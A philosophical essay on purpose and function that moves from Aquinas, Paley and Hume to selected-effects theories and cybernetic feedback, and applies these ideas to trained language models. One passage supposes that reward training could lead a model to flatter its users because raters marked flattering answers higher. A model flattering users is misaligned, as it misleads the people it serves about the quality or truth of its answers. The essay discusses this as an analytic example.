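It is not obvious whether a clock is more like the arrow or the stone. The arrow gets only a push, but the clock's wheels go on controlling its motion after the clockmaker has left, which makes it seem more like the stone. Aquinas would object that the clockmaker has only rearranged brass and iron, which already had natures of their own. Gaine explains in *God is an Artificer* that for Aquinas a human craftsman always starts from existing material, whereas God gives a thing its whole being. Aquinas could therefore call natural things the artefacts of God, in a way, and also hold that their purposes are intrinsic. So being made does not by itself prevent a thing from having a purpose of its own. Aquinas denies such purposes to clocks because human makers are not powerful enough to give them.

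*Question Twenty-Two* also contains a principle that does not hold for human makers. Aquinas writes that whatever someone directs is inclined to what the director intends, as an arrow is directed to the target the archer aims at. This may hold for God, as Aquinas conceives him. But a homing torpedo that circled a decoy was following exactly the inclination its engineers had built into it, and they had intended something else. Unlike an arrow that misses, a machine with a built-in tendency can have a target its maker never wanted.

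### The liana and the hammock

Edward Feser, a present-day follower of Aquinas, draws a sharper line between nature and art. In *Aristotle's Revenge*, he imagines Tarzan making a hammock out of lianas, a kind of climbing vine. Lianas take in water and grow in their own way without anybody making them do so, but they have no tendency to function as a bed, so Tarzan has to impose that purpose on them. Feser says we can find out what lianas tend towards by examining them, just as we can find out that copper conducts electricity, whether or not we believe in God. He agrees with Aquinas that the tendency ultimately comes from God, but he thinks showing this takes further argument.

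Feser's case is easier to make with a hammock, which only hangs in place, than with a thermostat. Copper and steel have no tendency of their own to keep a room at twenty degrees, but the assembled thermostat does. Feser could reply that this tendency depends on an arrangement that somebody imposed on the metals. But a liana's tendency to climb trees also depends on how its materials are arranged, since carbon, hydrogen and oxygen have no such tendency of their own.

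To keep the contrast, he has to say that the liana's materials have become a single thing with a single nature, while the metals in the thermostat are still just metals in a certain arrangement. Aristotelians express this by saying that the liana has a "substantial form" and the thermostat only an "accidental" one. Someone who does not believe in substantial forms will see mainly a difference in history, since a person put together the thermostat but not the liana.

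Feser uses the contrast against William Paley, an English clergyman whose argument from a watch to God is the best-known modern argument from design. In *Thomism versus design argument*, Feser (2011) accuses Paley of treating living things as artefacts. He thinks arguments like Paley's lead away from God, because they arrive at a craftsman much like us, only far cleverer. He quotes the philosopher Christopher Martin, who says that such a craftsman might want oak trees and so have to fiddle about with acorns, whereas God could have had oak trees at once. According to Martin, God wants the whole arrangement in which acorns are for the sake of oaks.

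George (2015), in *Thomistic Rebuttal of Some Common Objections to Paley’s Argument From Design*, accepts Feser's distinction between natural and artificial things but denies that the Fifth Way uses it. A washing machine regularly acts so as to obtain the best, just as a plant does, so the first half of the argument would apply to it too. If Aquinas had put inner directedness into his premise about natural things, he would have assumed what he was trying to prove. The arrow in his argument also gets its direction from outside. George adds that Paley's argument doesn't depend on the distinction either. Paley infers an intelligent cause from parts that serve a goal, and he could do so whether the cause had imposed the goal or built it in.

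George is right about the wording of the Fifth Way. If, as she reads it, roots and washing machines satisfy the premise equally well, then we cannot use the premise to decide whether a thing's purpose is its own. Someone who accepts the argument would learn that the root has a director, but would still have to find out by other means whether the root's purpose is its own.

### Clocks and the definition of nature

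Aquinas died in 1274, before or around the time the first mechanical clocks appeared, so he was probably thinking of water clocks. Mechanical clocks were a problem for anyone who defined natural things by an inner principle of motion, because such a clock seems to move by itself once somebody has set it going. The fourteenth-century philosopher John Buridan remarked that a clock has the principle of its motion in itself, as a candle has the principle of burning its wick.

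*Clocks, Automata and the Mechanization of Nature (1300–1600)* (2022) describes how philosophers tried to save the distinction. In the sixteenth century, Alessandro Piccolomini answered that a clock moves because its weight is heavy, and that heaviness is natural to the weight. This repeats the reasoning about the iron knife. The argument became less convincing as clockmakers turned to coiled springs, although a defender could still say that steel naturally springs back.

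Piccolomini's contemporary Crisostomo Javelli made a more useful distinction. He noted that a craftsman who shapes a stone affects how it moves, since a ball rolls more readily than a slab, but that the stone moves down only because of its natural weight. The same distinction fits a clock well. Its weight would fall anyway, but the clock is useful for telling the time because the escapement makes the weight fall in small, equal steps.

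Giacomo Zabarella, who taught at Padua, gave up the old definition. He admitted that a clock has an inner principle of motion, but said it has this only by accident, because somebody arranged its materials. A natural thing has its principle by being what it is. Zabarella also observed that a natural form can produce another of the same kind, as an olive tree does, while an artificial form never does so without a craftsman. This second difference is easier to check, but it no longer separates nature from art. A computer worm, which nobody considers a natural thing, copies itself from machine to machine without further help from its programmer.

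Other writers used clocks to explain nature. In the fourteenth century, Nicole Oresme compared God's creation of the heavens to a man who makes a clock and lets it run by itself. The astronomer Johannes Kepler wrote that the celestial machine was a kind of clockwork and not a divine being. He added that someone who thinks a clock is alive gives it the glory that belongs to its maker. In the seventeenth century, René Descartes wrote in his *Principles of Philosophy* that he recognised no difference between artefacts and natural bodies except that the mechanisms of artefacts are mostly large enough to see.

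Descartes held that the liana and the clock are the same sort of thing, and he denied that either has purposes of its own. If they are the same sort of thing, one could instead conclude that a clock has such purposes, as Feser says a liana does.

### Descartes's badly made clock

In the sixth of his *Meditations* (1641), Descartes considers a badly made clock that tells the wrong time. It follows the laws of nature as closely as a good clock does. We call it faulty because we compare it with what the clockmaker wanted. Descartes then applies this to the human body. A man with dropsy, a disease in which fluid builds up in the body, may have a dry throat and want to drink, although drinking will make him worse. If we consider his body only as a machine, it too follows the laws of nature. To say that it has departed from its nature is to apply a label that depends on our thought and refers to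 nothing in the body itself.

This seems right about the clock. Every wheel in a slow clock turns just as the forces on it require. A physicist with a complete description of the wheels could not tell that the clock was slow unless he also knew the time and knew that the hands were there to show it. But the label isn't arbitrary, because the clockmaker meant the hands to show the time and a customer bought the clock for that reason. Someone who said the clock was for scaring pigeons would be wrong, unless its owner had put it in the garden to do that. The clock's purpose depends on the people who make and use it, while the arrangement that lets it serve them is in the clock itself.

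Descartes held, however, that when we consider the sick man's mind and body together, his harmful thirst is a real error of nature and not just a label. But he also held that animals have no minds, so on his view a dog with the same disease would have nothing really wrong with it. That is hard to believe, because the disease may kill the dog whatever anybody thinks about it. A clock that runs ten minutes slow can last as long as an accurate one, while a dog lives only as long as its heart and kidneys work. Descartes's comparison leaves out this difference, which remains even if dogs and clocks follow the same physical laws.

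### Paley's watch

In *Natural Theology* (1802), Paley imagines finding a stone on a heath and says that, for all he knows, it has always been there. He could not say this about a watch, because its parts are shaped and put together to produce motion, and that motion is regulated to show the hour. He concludes that the watch must have had a maker "who comprehended its construction and designed its use".

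Paley then argued that living things have the same feature. He compared the eye with a telescope, since both bend light to form an image. A fish's lens is much rounder than a land animal's because it has to focus light that arrives through water. Paley thought one such example was enough, so the eye would prove his conclusion without the ear, even though nobody could explain the spleen. He also considered a watch that could produce other watches. Someone who found such a watch would no longer suppose that a craftsman had made that very one, but would still have to explain why its parts fitted together for a purpose.

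George thinks that Paley's argument is very close to the Fifth Way, but the two arguments start from different evidence. Paley infers a maker from a complex arrangement of parts. He sets the stone aside at the beginning, and later excludes minerals and the stars, because he cannot see any parts working together in them. Aquinas can start from a falling stone, because he needs only a steady tendency towards what is best for the thing, however simple that thing is. If Paley found an arrow on the heath, he could infer from its point, shaft and feathers that somebody had made it, whereas Aquinas would infer from its flight to the target that somebody had shot it.

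As George admits, it is clear what good an eye does for an animal but not what good a rock tends to. Paley's evidence is therefore better on this point, but it covers much less of nature. Aquinas sometimes argues from arrangement too, as when he borrows Cicero's example in the *Summa* of someone who enters a well-ordered house and infers that somebody intended the order. Unlike Paley, however, Aquinas does not rely solely on arrangement, so his argument would stand without this example.

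Paley concluded that the watch had a maker who understood its construction and designed its use. A language model's developers designed its use, but they did not understand its construction beforehand, because the weights came from training. Its vast number of connections still work together to produce useful text, so parts can be well adjusted to an end without anyone having understood the adjustment. George could correctly reply that the developers set up the training, but this supports only a weaker principle than Paley's, that somebody wanted a result of roughly this kind.

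### Hume's objections

David Hume died in 1776, long before Paley's book came out, but his *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion* (1779) attack arguments of the same type. Philo, the sceptic in the dialogue, says that we infer a builder from a house because we have experience of builders and houses, but that we have no experience of worlds being made. He also asks why a designed world should have only one designer, since many people join in building a ship. He adds that the shipbuilder might be a stupid workman who copied a design that others had improved over many generations.

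George fairly replies that the objection about many gods is beside the point, because an argument for an intelligent cause doesn't fail just because it doesn't say how many such causes there are. She also denies that Paley was arguing by analogy. In her view, the watch only illustrates the universal principle that anything with parts ordered to a goal has an intelligent cause.

If so, it does not matter how closely an eye resembles a watch, but we still need a reason to believe the principle. George suggests that we might grasp it through examples, as we grasp that a whole is greater than its part. She concedes that it does not seem self-evident, because some people deny it. If our experience of watches and telescopes supports it, Philo can repeat his point about experience.

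Philo also questions whether order has to come from a mind. He mentions a story, attributed to the Brahmins, that an infinite spider spun the world out of its own body. We find this ridiculous because we think little of spiders, but on a planet inhabited only by spiders it would seem as natural as the idea of a designer seems to us. We constantly see trees come from seeds and animals from eggs, and Philo asks why an orderly system could not be spun "from the belly as well as from the brain". Aquinas would answer that the spider too needs a mind to direct it, because it is a product of divine art as a clock is a product of human art. But although we have seen clockmakers make clocks, we have not seen a separate mind direct a spider as it makes a web.

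## Function: what a part, a tool or a trained network is for

A silk gland that makes no silk has gone wrong, whether or not a mind directs the spider. Saying so assumes that the gland has a function. Descartes explained a clock's faults by comparing the clock with what its maker wanted, but this explanation works for glands and hearts only if they had a maker too. Since the 1970s, philosophers have tried to explain functions without assuming that anyone directs nature, and several of their accounts cover tools as well as organs.

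Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, lists what a theory of function should do. It should distinguish a function from a lucky accident. A nose helps its owner breathe and also holds up his glasses, but only breathing is its function. The theory should also make sense of how biologists cite a trait's function to explain why the trait exists. Finally, it should allow a thing to have a function that it cannot perform, as when an arm is injured in a skiing accident.

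### Why the thing is there

In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a result of X's being there. A heart is there because it pumps blood, and the pumping results from its being there. The same is true of a clock's escapement, which lets the wheels move in equal steps. Both also make noise, but that is not their function, because neither is there for the noise it makes. Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, thinks Wright's article decisively changed the debate and much of the later work refined his idea.

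The word "because" is the difficulty, since the pumping comes after the heart and it is unclear how it could explain the heart's presence. Wright denied that he was talking about what earlier hearts had done. Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, objects that Wright never explains how one fact about the present can cause another. Wright's formula also covers things that have no function. The philosopher Christopher Boorse imagined a scientist who notices poisonous gas escaping from a hose and passes out before he can mend it. The leak meets the formula because it is still there because it releases gas, and the gas comes out because the leak is there.

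The usual repair, which philosophers call the selected effects theory, adds the history that Wright left out. According to the leading hypothesis, stripes deter biting flies, and natural selection favoured the striped ancestors of today's zebras because flies troubled them less. On this account, zebras have stripes now because of what earlier stripes did, so no effect has to come before its cause.

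Neander (1991), in *Functions as Selected Effects*, gives a version for living things. As the philosopher David Buller quotes it, a part's function is whatever parts of its type did that contributed to the "inclusive fitness" of the organism's ancestors and that caused natural selection to favour the genes behind the part. Inclusive fitness is success in passing on one's genes, including the copies that relatives pass on.

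Millikan's version also covers behaviour, words and tools. She calls a thing's own function its "proper function", and a thing can have one in roughly two ways. It may be a copy of earlier things that did something, and exist because they did it, as a heart exists because earlier hearts pumped blood. Or something that already has a function may produce it as a means of performing that function, which gives it what Millikan calls a derived proper function. On her view, a person's intention to open a tin has the function of getting the tin open, so a tool he makes to carry out that intention is for opening tins.

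An obvious objection is that William Harvey discovered what the heart was for in the seventeenth century, long before anyone knew about natural selection. Millikan replies that she is saying what functions turned out to be, as chemists did when they said that gold is the element with atomic number 79, and not analysing what people mean by "function". Harvey could recognise a function without knowing this, just as jewellers could recognise gold. Neander defends the same theory but thinks it is a mistake to give up analysing concepts, which she considers an important part of the philosophy of science.

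### What the thing contributes

In *Functional Analysis*, Cummins (1975) thinks that Wright and most others asked the wrong question. In his view, scientists who talk about functions are mainly explaining how a larger system manages to do something. An assembly line can produce cars because each worker can do a simple task and the tasks come in the right order. A worker's function is whatever he does that helps explain how the line produces cars.

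Cummins defines functions relative to such an explanation. A part has the function of doing F, relative to an explanation of some capacity of a system, if and only if the part can do F in that system and the explanation correctly accounts for the capacity partly by citing that ability. A clock's escapement has the function of releasing the weight in equal steps because its ability to do so helps explain how the clock keeps time.

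He does not think evolution can show that a part's function explains why the part is there. Many single-celled freshwater animals have a contractile vacuole, a small sac that pumps out excess water. Some marine species have the sac too, although their problem is too little water. An animal gets its vacuole from an inherited genetic plan, whatever the vacuole does for it, and natural selection can only eliminate bad plans, not create new ones.

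This is right about the individual animal. Garson (2024), in *Functions and Populations*, likewise doubts that selection explains why one particular zebra has stripes, since that depends on the zebra's own genes and development. But a biologist who says that stripes are for deterring flies wants to explain why zebras in general have them, and weeding out can explain that.

### Noise, breakdowns and a heart without a history

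Selected effects theorists can easily say why a heart is for pumping and not for making a noise, since the noise did nothing for our ancestors. Cummins has more difficulty, because someone might want to explain the sound of the circulatory system, and the heart contributes the throb. He answers that functional explanations are worth giving when simple abilities, suitably organised, add up to something more sophisticated and of a different kind, which rules out several sounds adding up to a sound. He accepts that this makes it a matter of degree whether we should speak of functions at all.

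Cummins's definition also seems to give clouds the function of making rain, relative to an explanation of how soil stays moist. Millikan accepts that clouds function as rain-makers in the water cycle, but says they have no purpose. Aristotle's opponent likewise held that rain does not fall in order to make corn grow. So we can use a function in Cummins's sense to explain how a thing works without implying that it has an end.

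A clock with a snapped mainspring is still for telling the time, although it can't do so. On Cummins's definition, though, a part must be able to perform its function. He allows in a footnote that people may say, with the designer in mind, that a device's function is to prevent accidents even if it can't prevent them, but he sets this usage aside because it plays no role in the science he is describing.

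Millikan's central case is the broken clock. She argues that a broken item belongs to its type because it has the right origin. A diseased heart is a heart because it descends from hearts that pumped, and their pumping sets the standard it fails to meet. Pointing out that normal members of the type work doesn't explain why an item that can't do the same is a member. In some types, most members may also fail, as when most mating displays attract no mate.

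An invention that has never worked has no working ancestors, so Millikan needs derived functions to account for it. She recalls Christopher Robin, who built a train brake out of "a string sort of thing" and called it a very good brake that hadn't worked yet. She points out that the joke is in calling it very good. It is still a brake, simply because he made it to stop a train. Wright's formula fits this case badly, since a brake that has never stopped a train can't be there because it stops trains.

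The historical theory also faces an awkward case, which Millikan herself raises. She imagines molecules coming together by pure chance to form an exact double of the reader. The double's heart would pump blood, but pumping would not be its function, because the heart would have no history. Cummins would give both hearts the same function. Millikan compares the double's heart to fool's gold, which only looks like gold. She adds that nothing remotely so complex has ever come about without the right kind of history.

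Millikan's verdict is easy to accept for a clock. If brass fell together by chance so that two hands went round at the right speeds, the result would not be for telling the time until somebody used it that way. The verdict is much harder to accept for a living double. If the double's heart stopped, it would die, and a surgeon would have the usual reason to restart the heart. Millikan could consistently reply that this would be bad for the double without being a malfunction. But then what is good or bad for a living thing doesn't depend on its history, so some philosophers look for functions in how an organism keeps itself alive now.

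### When makers and users disagree

The obvious source of an artefact's function is its maker's intention. *Functions From Regulation* illustrates this view with a stapler. Someone intended to make objects that would staple sheets of paper together, so that is what the stapler is for, and if it is loaded and won't staple, something is wrong with it.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett denies that the designer's intentions matter, because someone may buy an old-fashioned iron as a doorstop or use a mainframe computer to anchor a boat. But Vermaas, Carrara and colleagues (2010), in *The Design Stance and Its Artefacts*, point out that he doesn't keep to this when he discusses how to predict a chess computer, because he relies on knowledge of how its programmers designed it. They use research in engineering, psychology and archaeology to argue that people sometimes describe artefacts with a designer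 in mind and sometimes just assign purposes to the parts.

Vermaas and Wybo Houkes have also developed an account based on "use plans", which are series of actions with an artefact that should achieve some goal. For an alarm clock, the plan is to wind it, set the alarm, leave it by the bed and get up when it rings. A designer's main job is to work out such a plan and communicate it to users. Roughly, the artefact's function is the capacity for which the designer chose it, provided there is good reason to believe it will help the plan succeed. If the owner forgets to wind the clock and so the alarm fails to ring, the clock has not malfunctioned, because the owner did not follow the plan. Users can also make their own plans, such as propping a door open with an iron.

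Beth Preston bases a thing's proper function on why people keep making things of its kind. Manufacturers keep producing clocks because earlier clocks told the time and people wanted more of them, so telling the time is a clock's proper function, whatever a particular clockmaker has in mind. On her view, a new invention has a use but no proper function yet. This seems wrong about Christopher Robin's brake, which was a failed brake from the start, and Millikan's derived functions explain that case better. But Preston's account is good at explaining how a function can change without any one person deciding to change it. Manufacturers first made pipe cleaners for cleaning tobacco pipes. People then started using them for children's crafts, and now manufacturers make thick, brightly coloured ones for that purpose.

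The maker settles what a thing is for at first, but others can change it later. A woman who props her door open with an iron gives the iron a new function in her house for as long as she uses it that way. If it slides on the floor, it is a bad doorstop, but that is not the manufacturer's fault. A use that a whole community shares has more authority. Cummins imagines a stone that fell from an ancient building and stuck upright in a mosaic, where local people have used it as a sundial for centuries. Telling the time is now its function. The stone is a counterexample to Wright's formula, because its function does not explain why it is there.

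### Three candidates for a network's function

A clockmaker wants a clock to tell the time, tests whether it does, and sells it to someone who wants to know the time. With a language model, the developers' intention, the behavior rewarded in training and the use people make of it can differ. Its developers may have intended a helpful and honest assistant. Training rewarded correct guesses at the next word and, later, answers that got high marks. Users have it write code, do their homework or keep them company.

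*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "agentic tool" for a system that can pursue specified goals with some autonomy, while its objectives remain grounded in human design and use. This description works as long as developers and users want the same thing from the system. If a user asks for a computer virus and the model refuses, it hasn't done what he wanted, but it hasn't malfunctioned either, at least on the use-plan account, because the developers' plan excludes such requests.

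A clockmaker can say what each wheel is for, but no developer chose a network's weights, so designers' intentions are less help in explaining its parts. The Anthropic researchers who found the rhyme "rabbit" represented in Claude 3.5 Haiku could not ask a programmer what the representation was for, so they explained it by its effect on the end of the line. This is the kind of explanation Cummins describes, because it accounts for the model's ability to rhyme by what a part contributes. But if the model had represented a word that did not rhyme, we could not tell from his definition that anything had gone wrong.

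The rewards used in training might supply the missing standard, but they can conflict with what the developers wanted. Suppose the people marking a model's answers unintentionally give slightly higher marks to flattering ones, and training therefore makes the model flatter its users. This is a defect by the standard of the developers' intentions. But if training is a kind of selection, the tendency to flatter exists because flattery got higher marks, and flattering users is its function.

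Garson accepts such conflicts in living things. The brain's reward system evolved to make us pursue food and sex, but in an addict it may also acquire the function of pursuing cocaine. He finds this result interesting rather than embarrassing. Developers can likewise say that one tendency in the model has the function of producing flattery, and that flattery is a defect in the model as a whole, but the second claim depends on what they want the model to do.

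### Does training count as selection?

The traditional selected effects theory requires copying, and the weights in a network have no offspring. Connections between brain cells have none either, but some last longer than others because of what they do, and Garson argues that this is enough to give them a function. He defines a trait's function as an activity that caused it to reproduce or persist better than the alternatives in a population. He also applies this to learning by trial and error. An infant may find that a piercing cry brings its father more reliably than a softer one, and so keep using the piercing cry. Attracting the father is then the function of that cry, even if evolution never favoured it.

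Critics replied that hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones, yet their hardness is not for resisting the sea. Garson answered that these rocks are not a population, because one rock's erosion has no effect on another's. The critics then described rocks grinding against each other in a pile, rocks moving down a mountainside, and rocks in a tumbling machine. Garson now requires the members of a population to use some common resource, so that one member's use helps or hinders the others, as when two mice run for the same food pellet. Rocks in a tumbler don't meet this requirement.

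Reinforcement learning comes fairly close to meeting it. The model produces various answers, and high marks make answers of the same kind more likely in future. Since the probabilities of all possible answers to a request add up to one, some answers can become more likely only if others become less likely. Calling probability a resource is a stretch, because an answer does not use it up as a mouse uses up a pellet. But the infant's two cries compete in much the same way, so anyone who thinks the piercing cry has acquired a function should probably think the same of a rewarded kind of answer.

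Pre-training fits Millikan's definition less well. The algorithm already has the correct next word, so it can calculate which small change to each weight would reduce the error. The network doesn't try several continuations of a text and keep the best. There is usually one network with one set of weights, so there is no obvious population to select from. Millikan's definition also requires earlier items that actually did the thing in question, while the calculation concerns what a small change would do.

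Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), argue that training is similar enough to natural selection to give a network's weights functions. Weights that reduce error tend to stay, they say, as traits that increase fitness do, and a set of weights has the function of doing what it did to reduce error. The main difference they see is that mutations are random, while training moves the weights towards lower error. They do not think this matters, because both processes give a clear sense of a goal and of normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it.

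They are right that selection does not require random variation. A breeder who could choose her animals' mutations would still be selecting when she kept the best calves. But this does not answer the objection that pre-training has no rival candidates. Their argument also comes close to assuming its conclusion, because the appeal to selection was supposed to explain where a standard of normal working comes from.

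A better defence is that pre-training repeats its small step an enormous number of times. If a pattern in the weights stops helping, later steps will tend to alter it, so the patterns in the finished network are mostly ones that stayed useful. A single network can also contain something like rivals. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, where four hours after ten o'clock is two o'clock. The network first memorised the examples, then switched to a general method that amounts to placing the numbers around a circle and adding there. This looks quite like one method outlasting another because of what it did.

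We may not need to settle this, because derived functions lead to a similar result. Brandon Conley, one of Garson's critics, argues that evolution gave the brain's mechanism for pruning connections a function, and that the remaining connections derive their functions from that mechanism. Roloff's *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* also addresses how a new trait can have a function when no process ever selected that trait. Developers use a training procedure to get a network that predicts text, so the network is for predicting text, and the parts that help it do this are for predicting text too, in their various ways. On this view, the functions all come from the developers, and accidental flattery is a by-product.

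Developers also select models in the ordinary way. They train several versions, keep the one that does best in tests, copy its weights onto thousands of machines, and withdraw it when customers prefer another. So a widely used model has a function on any of the historical accounts. The only doubt is whether pre-training by itself, apart from anyone's purposes, gives functions to the model's parts.

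### From function to content

The doubt matters because some philosophers use functions to explain how a state of a brain or a machine can be about something, a theory called teleosemantics. A toad has a perceptual state that occurs when something small, dark and moving passes, and toads with this state caught more flies. On one version of the theory, the state represents small, dark, moving things because its function is to occur when they are there. If it occurs when nothing is there, the toad has made a mistake. Without functions, we could say only that the state sometimes occurs with such things and sometimes without them.

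Goldstein and Levinstein apply this to language models, and their best example is a small model called Othello-GPT. Researchers trained it only on lists of moves in Othello, a game for two players who place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. The training data included neither the board nor the rules. The researchers then trained a second program to identify, from the model's internal activity, whether each square was black, white or empty, and its error rate was 1.7 per cent. When they altered that activity to represent a different position, the model's predicted moves changed to match, including some that were illegal in the actual position.

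Some activity in the model clearly tracks the board. If that activity also has the function of tracking the board, then the altered activity is wrong as well as different. Training preserves weights, however, while the activity disappears once the model has made its prediction. The activity can still have a derived function, which it gets from the function of the weights that produce it. If the weights have the function of producing activity that matches the board, then the activity has the function of matching it.

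A common objection is that training rewarded these models for predicting words, not for representing the world. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that representing the world can be a means of predicting words. This is plainly true in Othello, because the legal moves depend on the position. The reply is weaker for ordinary text, because people often write false things and pre-training rewards a network for completing a popular misconception as most people would. So some of the network's states may have the function of tracking what people write rather than what is true. Post-training changes this to some extent when it rewards accurate answers.

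The evidence about what models represent is also mixed. Goldstein and Levinstein mention findings that Othello-GPT chooses its moves by thousands of narrow rules instead of a few general principles, and that other models formed incoherent maps of a city. They still think the case for representation is strong. They are less sure that language models have beliefs and desires, because these also require stable dispositions to act. They find the evidence for such dispositions suggestive but inconclusive.

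A model could lack a goal even if every part of it has a function and some of its states are about the world. A clock is for telling the time, but nothing in it works to bring the hands to the right time. A model fresh from pre-training may be similar. It is for predicting text, but if accurate prediction were its goal, we would expect it to steer conversations towards subjects it usually predicts correctly. Pre-training never rewarded such steering, because the model's guesses did not affect the text it had to predict.

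## Goal-seeking by feedback: the homing torpedo and the arrow

Engineers built devices that steer long before anyone had a theory of steering. In the third century BC, Ktesibios, a barber and mechanic in Alexandria, made a water clock that needed a steady flow. Water runs out of a full vessel faster than out of a half-empty one, so he had to keep the level constant. According to *The Engineering of Purpose*, his solution resembled the tank of a modern toilet. When the water drops, a float drops with it and opens a valve, and the incoming water lifts the float until the valve closes. The float and valve steered, because they brought the water back to its level whenever it fell. The clock as a whole did not, since nothing in it would have corrected a pointer that someone had set wrong.

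In negative feedback, a device registers how far it is from a target state and acts to reduce that distance. Positive feedback increases a deviation, as when a microphone is too close to its loudspeaker and the sound builds to a howl.

The theory came out of work during the Second World War, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would forecast where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. The project failed, but according to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as closing the gap between a present state and an intended one. He and Bigelow developed this idea with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth in the 1943 paper in which they called a target-seeking torpedo intrinsically purposeful. The paper helped found cybernetics, the study of control and communication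 in animals and machines.

### The classification of 1943

Rosenblueth and colleagues study a thing from the outside. They look at what affects it and what it does to its surroundings, and they set aside how it works inside. They then narrow down the idea of behaviour in five steps:

1. Behaviour is any change in a thing relative to its surroundings.
2. Behaviour is active if the thing itself is the source of the energy, and passive otherwise. A thrown object behaves passively.
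3. Active behaviour is purposeful if we may interpret it as directed to a goal, which is a final condition where the thing reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with something else.
4. Purposeful behaviour is "teleological" if signals from the goal correct it along the way, by negative feedback.
5. Teleological behaviour is predictive if the thing heads for where the goal is going to be.

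A clock passes the second step, because it stores the energy that moves its hands, but fails the third. A gun also fails the third, since one can fire it at random. The paper uses these examples against the view that all machines are purposeful. A homing torpedo passes the fourth step. A snake striking at a frog passes the third but fails the fourth, because the strike is over before information about the frog's movements could change it.

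An amoeba follows whatever it reacts to, while a cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse will be. Someone who throws a stone at a moving target has to predict the paths of both the target and the stone, and the paper ranks shooting with a bow higher still. This ranking puts the archer in Aquinas's example among the most advanced predictors, but the arrow in flight is just a thrown object.

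The paper excludes the arrow because the arrow has no energy supply of its own, which is an odd reason. A firework rocket has one and is no better at finding a target. A soaring gull takes its energy from the wind, so the paper counts its flight as passive, but the gull may well be steering towards a fish. A better reason to exclude the arrow is that it cannot register the target and respond to it.

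The paper is also unclear about whether purpose requires feedback. It says that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require feedback, but then describes some that lacks it, such as a snake's strike. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, suggests that a signal from the goal only sets off the strike, whereas in teleological behaviour such signals keep guiding the movement.

Feedback helps with the medieval puzzle of how a house that does not exist yet could explain what its builders are doing. The noise reaching the torpedo's microphones now turns its rudder, which changes the noise that reaches them a moment later. Each cause in this loop comes before its effect, so the torpedo's future collision with a submarine does not turn the rudder.

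### An arrow and a homing device in numbers

Suppose someone aims an arrow and a homing device perfectly, but just after launch each target moves eight metres to the left. The arrow receives no signal from its target, so it will miss by eight metres. The homing device measures its error at regular intervals and halves it each time, so after *n* corrections the error is 8 × (1/2)<sup>*n*</sup> metres. After the third correction, both targets move another three metres to the left.

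| | Arrow's error | Homing device's error |
|---|---|---|
| Before any correction | 8 m | 8 m |
| After 1 correction | 8 m | 4 m |
| After 2 corrections | 8 m | 2 m |
| After 3 corrections | 8 m | 1 m |
| Targets move another 3 m | 11 m | 4 m |
| After 4 corrections | 11 m | 2 m |
| After 5 corrections | 11 m | 1 m |

Both movements of the target add to the arrow's error for good, but their effect on the device's error halves with every correction.

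An archer with a full quiver can produce the same sequence. If his first arrow misses by eight metres and he corrects his aim by half of each miss, the next three will miss by four, two and one. He needs a new arrow for each correction because he makes the corrections himself. A homing torpedo corrects its own course, so it makes them all in a single run.

Aquinas could still say, correctly, that engineers gave the torpedo its tendency. But directing a mindless thing involves both deciding what it should head for and finding out where that target is. Aquinas's archer does both, while the torpedo's engineers do only the first, and they can do it years before the submarine it hits has left the shipyard.

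A clock that is ten minutes slow is like the arrow because its error stays the same. A radio-controlled clock picks up a time signal and resets itself to match. Both clocks have the function of telling the time, but only the radio-controlled one steers towards the right time.

Prediction matters when a target keeps moving. If the target moves one metre further away after every correction, the device's error goes from 8 metres to 5, 3.5 and 2.75, and levels off at 2, where each correction removes one metre and the target's next move adds it back. A device that could predict the target's movement, like the cat and unlike the amoeba, would correct for the next metre in advance and bring its error down towards zero again.

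A device can also correct too strongly. If each correction is two and a half times the error, an error of 8 metres on one side becomes 12 metres on the other, then 18, then 27. In this simple model, the error shrinks only if each correction is less than twice the error. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a machine that chases a light and overshoots it by more each time until it misses altogether. They compare it to a patient with damage to the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. His hand is steady at rest, but when he lifts a glass of water to his mouth, the hand swings more and more widely as it gets closer, and the water spills.

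The comparison began as a guess about people based on machines. Nahas recounts that Wiener asked Rosenblueth whether any illness made patients overshoot in this way, and that Rosenblueth immediately named purpose tremor. The paper then proposed that the cerebellum's main function is to control feedback in purposeful movement. Physiologists could test that idea, so describing machines and patients in the same terms was useful even if the two differ in other ways.

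### Does the definition admit too much?

Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, points out that if behaviour is any change relative to the surroundings, a motionless object behaves whenever things move around it. He also notes that the paper he is criticising does not define "correlation", so he takes the word in its ordinary sense, in which two things are correlated if they stand in some mutual relation. A stone that rolls down a hill and stops against a tree has then reached a definite relation to the tree, and nothing in the definition of a goal prevents the tree from being the stone's goal.

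The 1943 classification could exclude the stone because the stone's behaviour is passive. But according to Nahas, Rosenblueth and Wiener's reply to Taylor, *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, broadened the definition further by allowing that some passive behaviour is purposeful, such as the movement of a compass needle or a weighted roulette wheel.

Rosenblueth and Wiener had a better answer in an example that *The Engineering of Purpose* quotes, in which a car follows a man along a road in order to run him down. They ask what important difference it would make to our analysis of the car's behaviour if mechanical sense organs and controls guided it instead of a human driver. In both cases we would look at the same evidence, such as whether the car turns when the man turns. The stone fails this test because it would have rolled straight past the tree if the tree had stood two metres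 to the left.

So a thing's goal has to affect what the thing does, not just be where it ends up. This improves on the definition by final condition, but it does not always tell us which goal a thing has. A driver who wanted to give the man back his wallet would make all the same turns, and only the last few metres would be different.

### The cat and the missing mouse

In 1959 the philosopher Israel Scheffler raised a different problem with signals from the goal. A cat may crouch at a mousehole waiting for a mouse when there is no mouse inside to send it signals. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, illustrate Scheffler's objection with people who can organise their lives around looking for the Holy Grail or the philosopher's stone, although neither exists.

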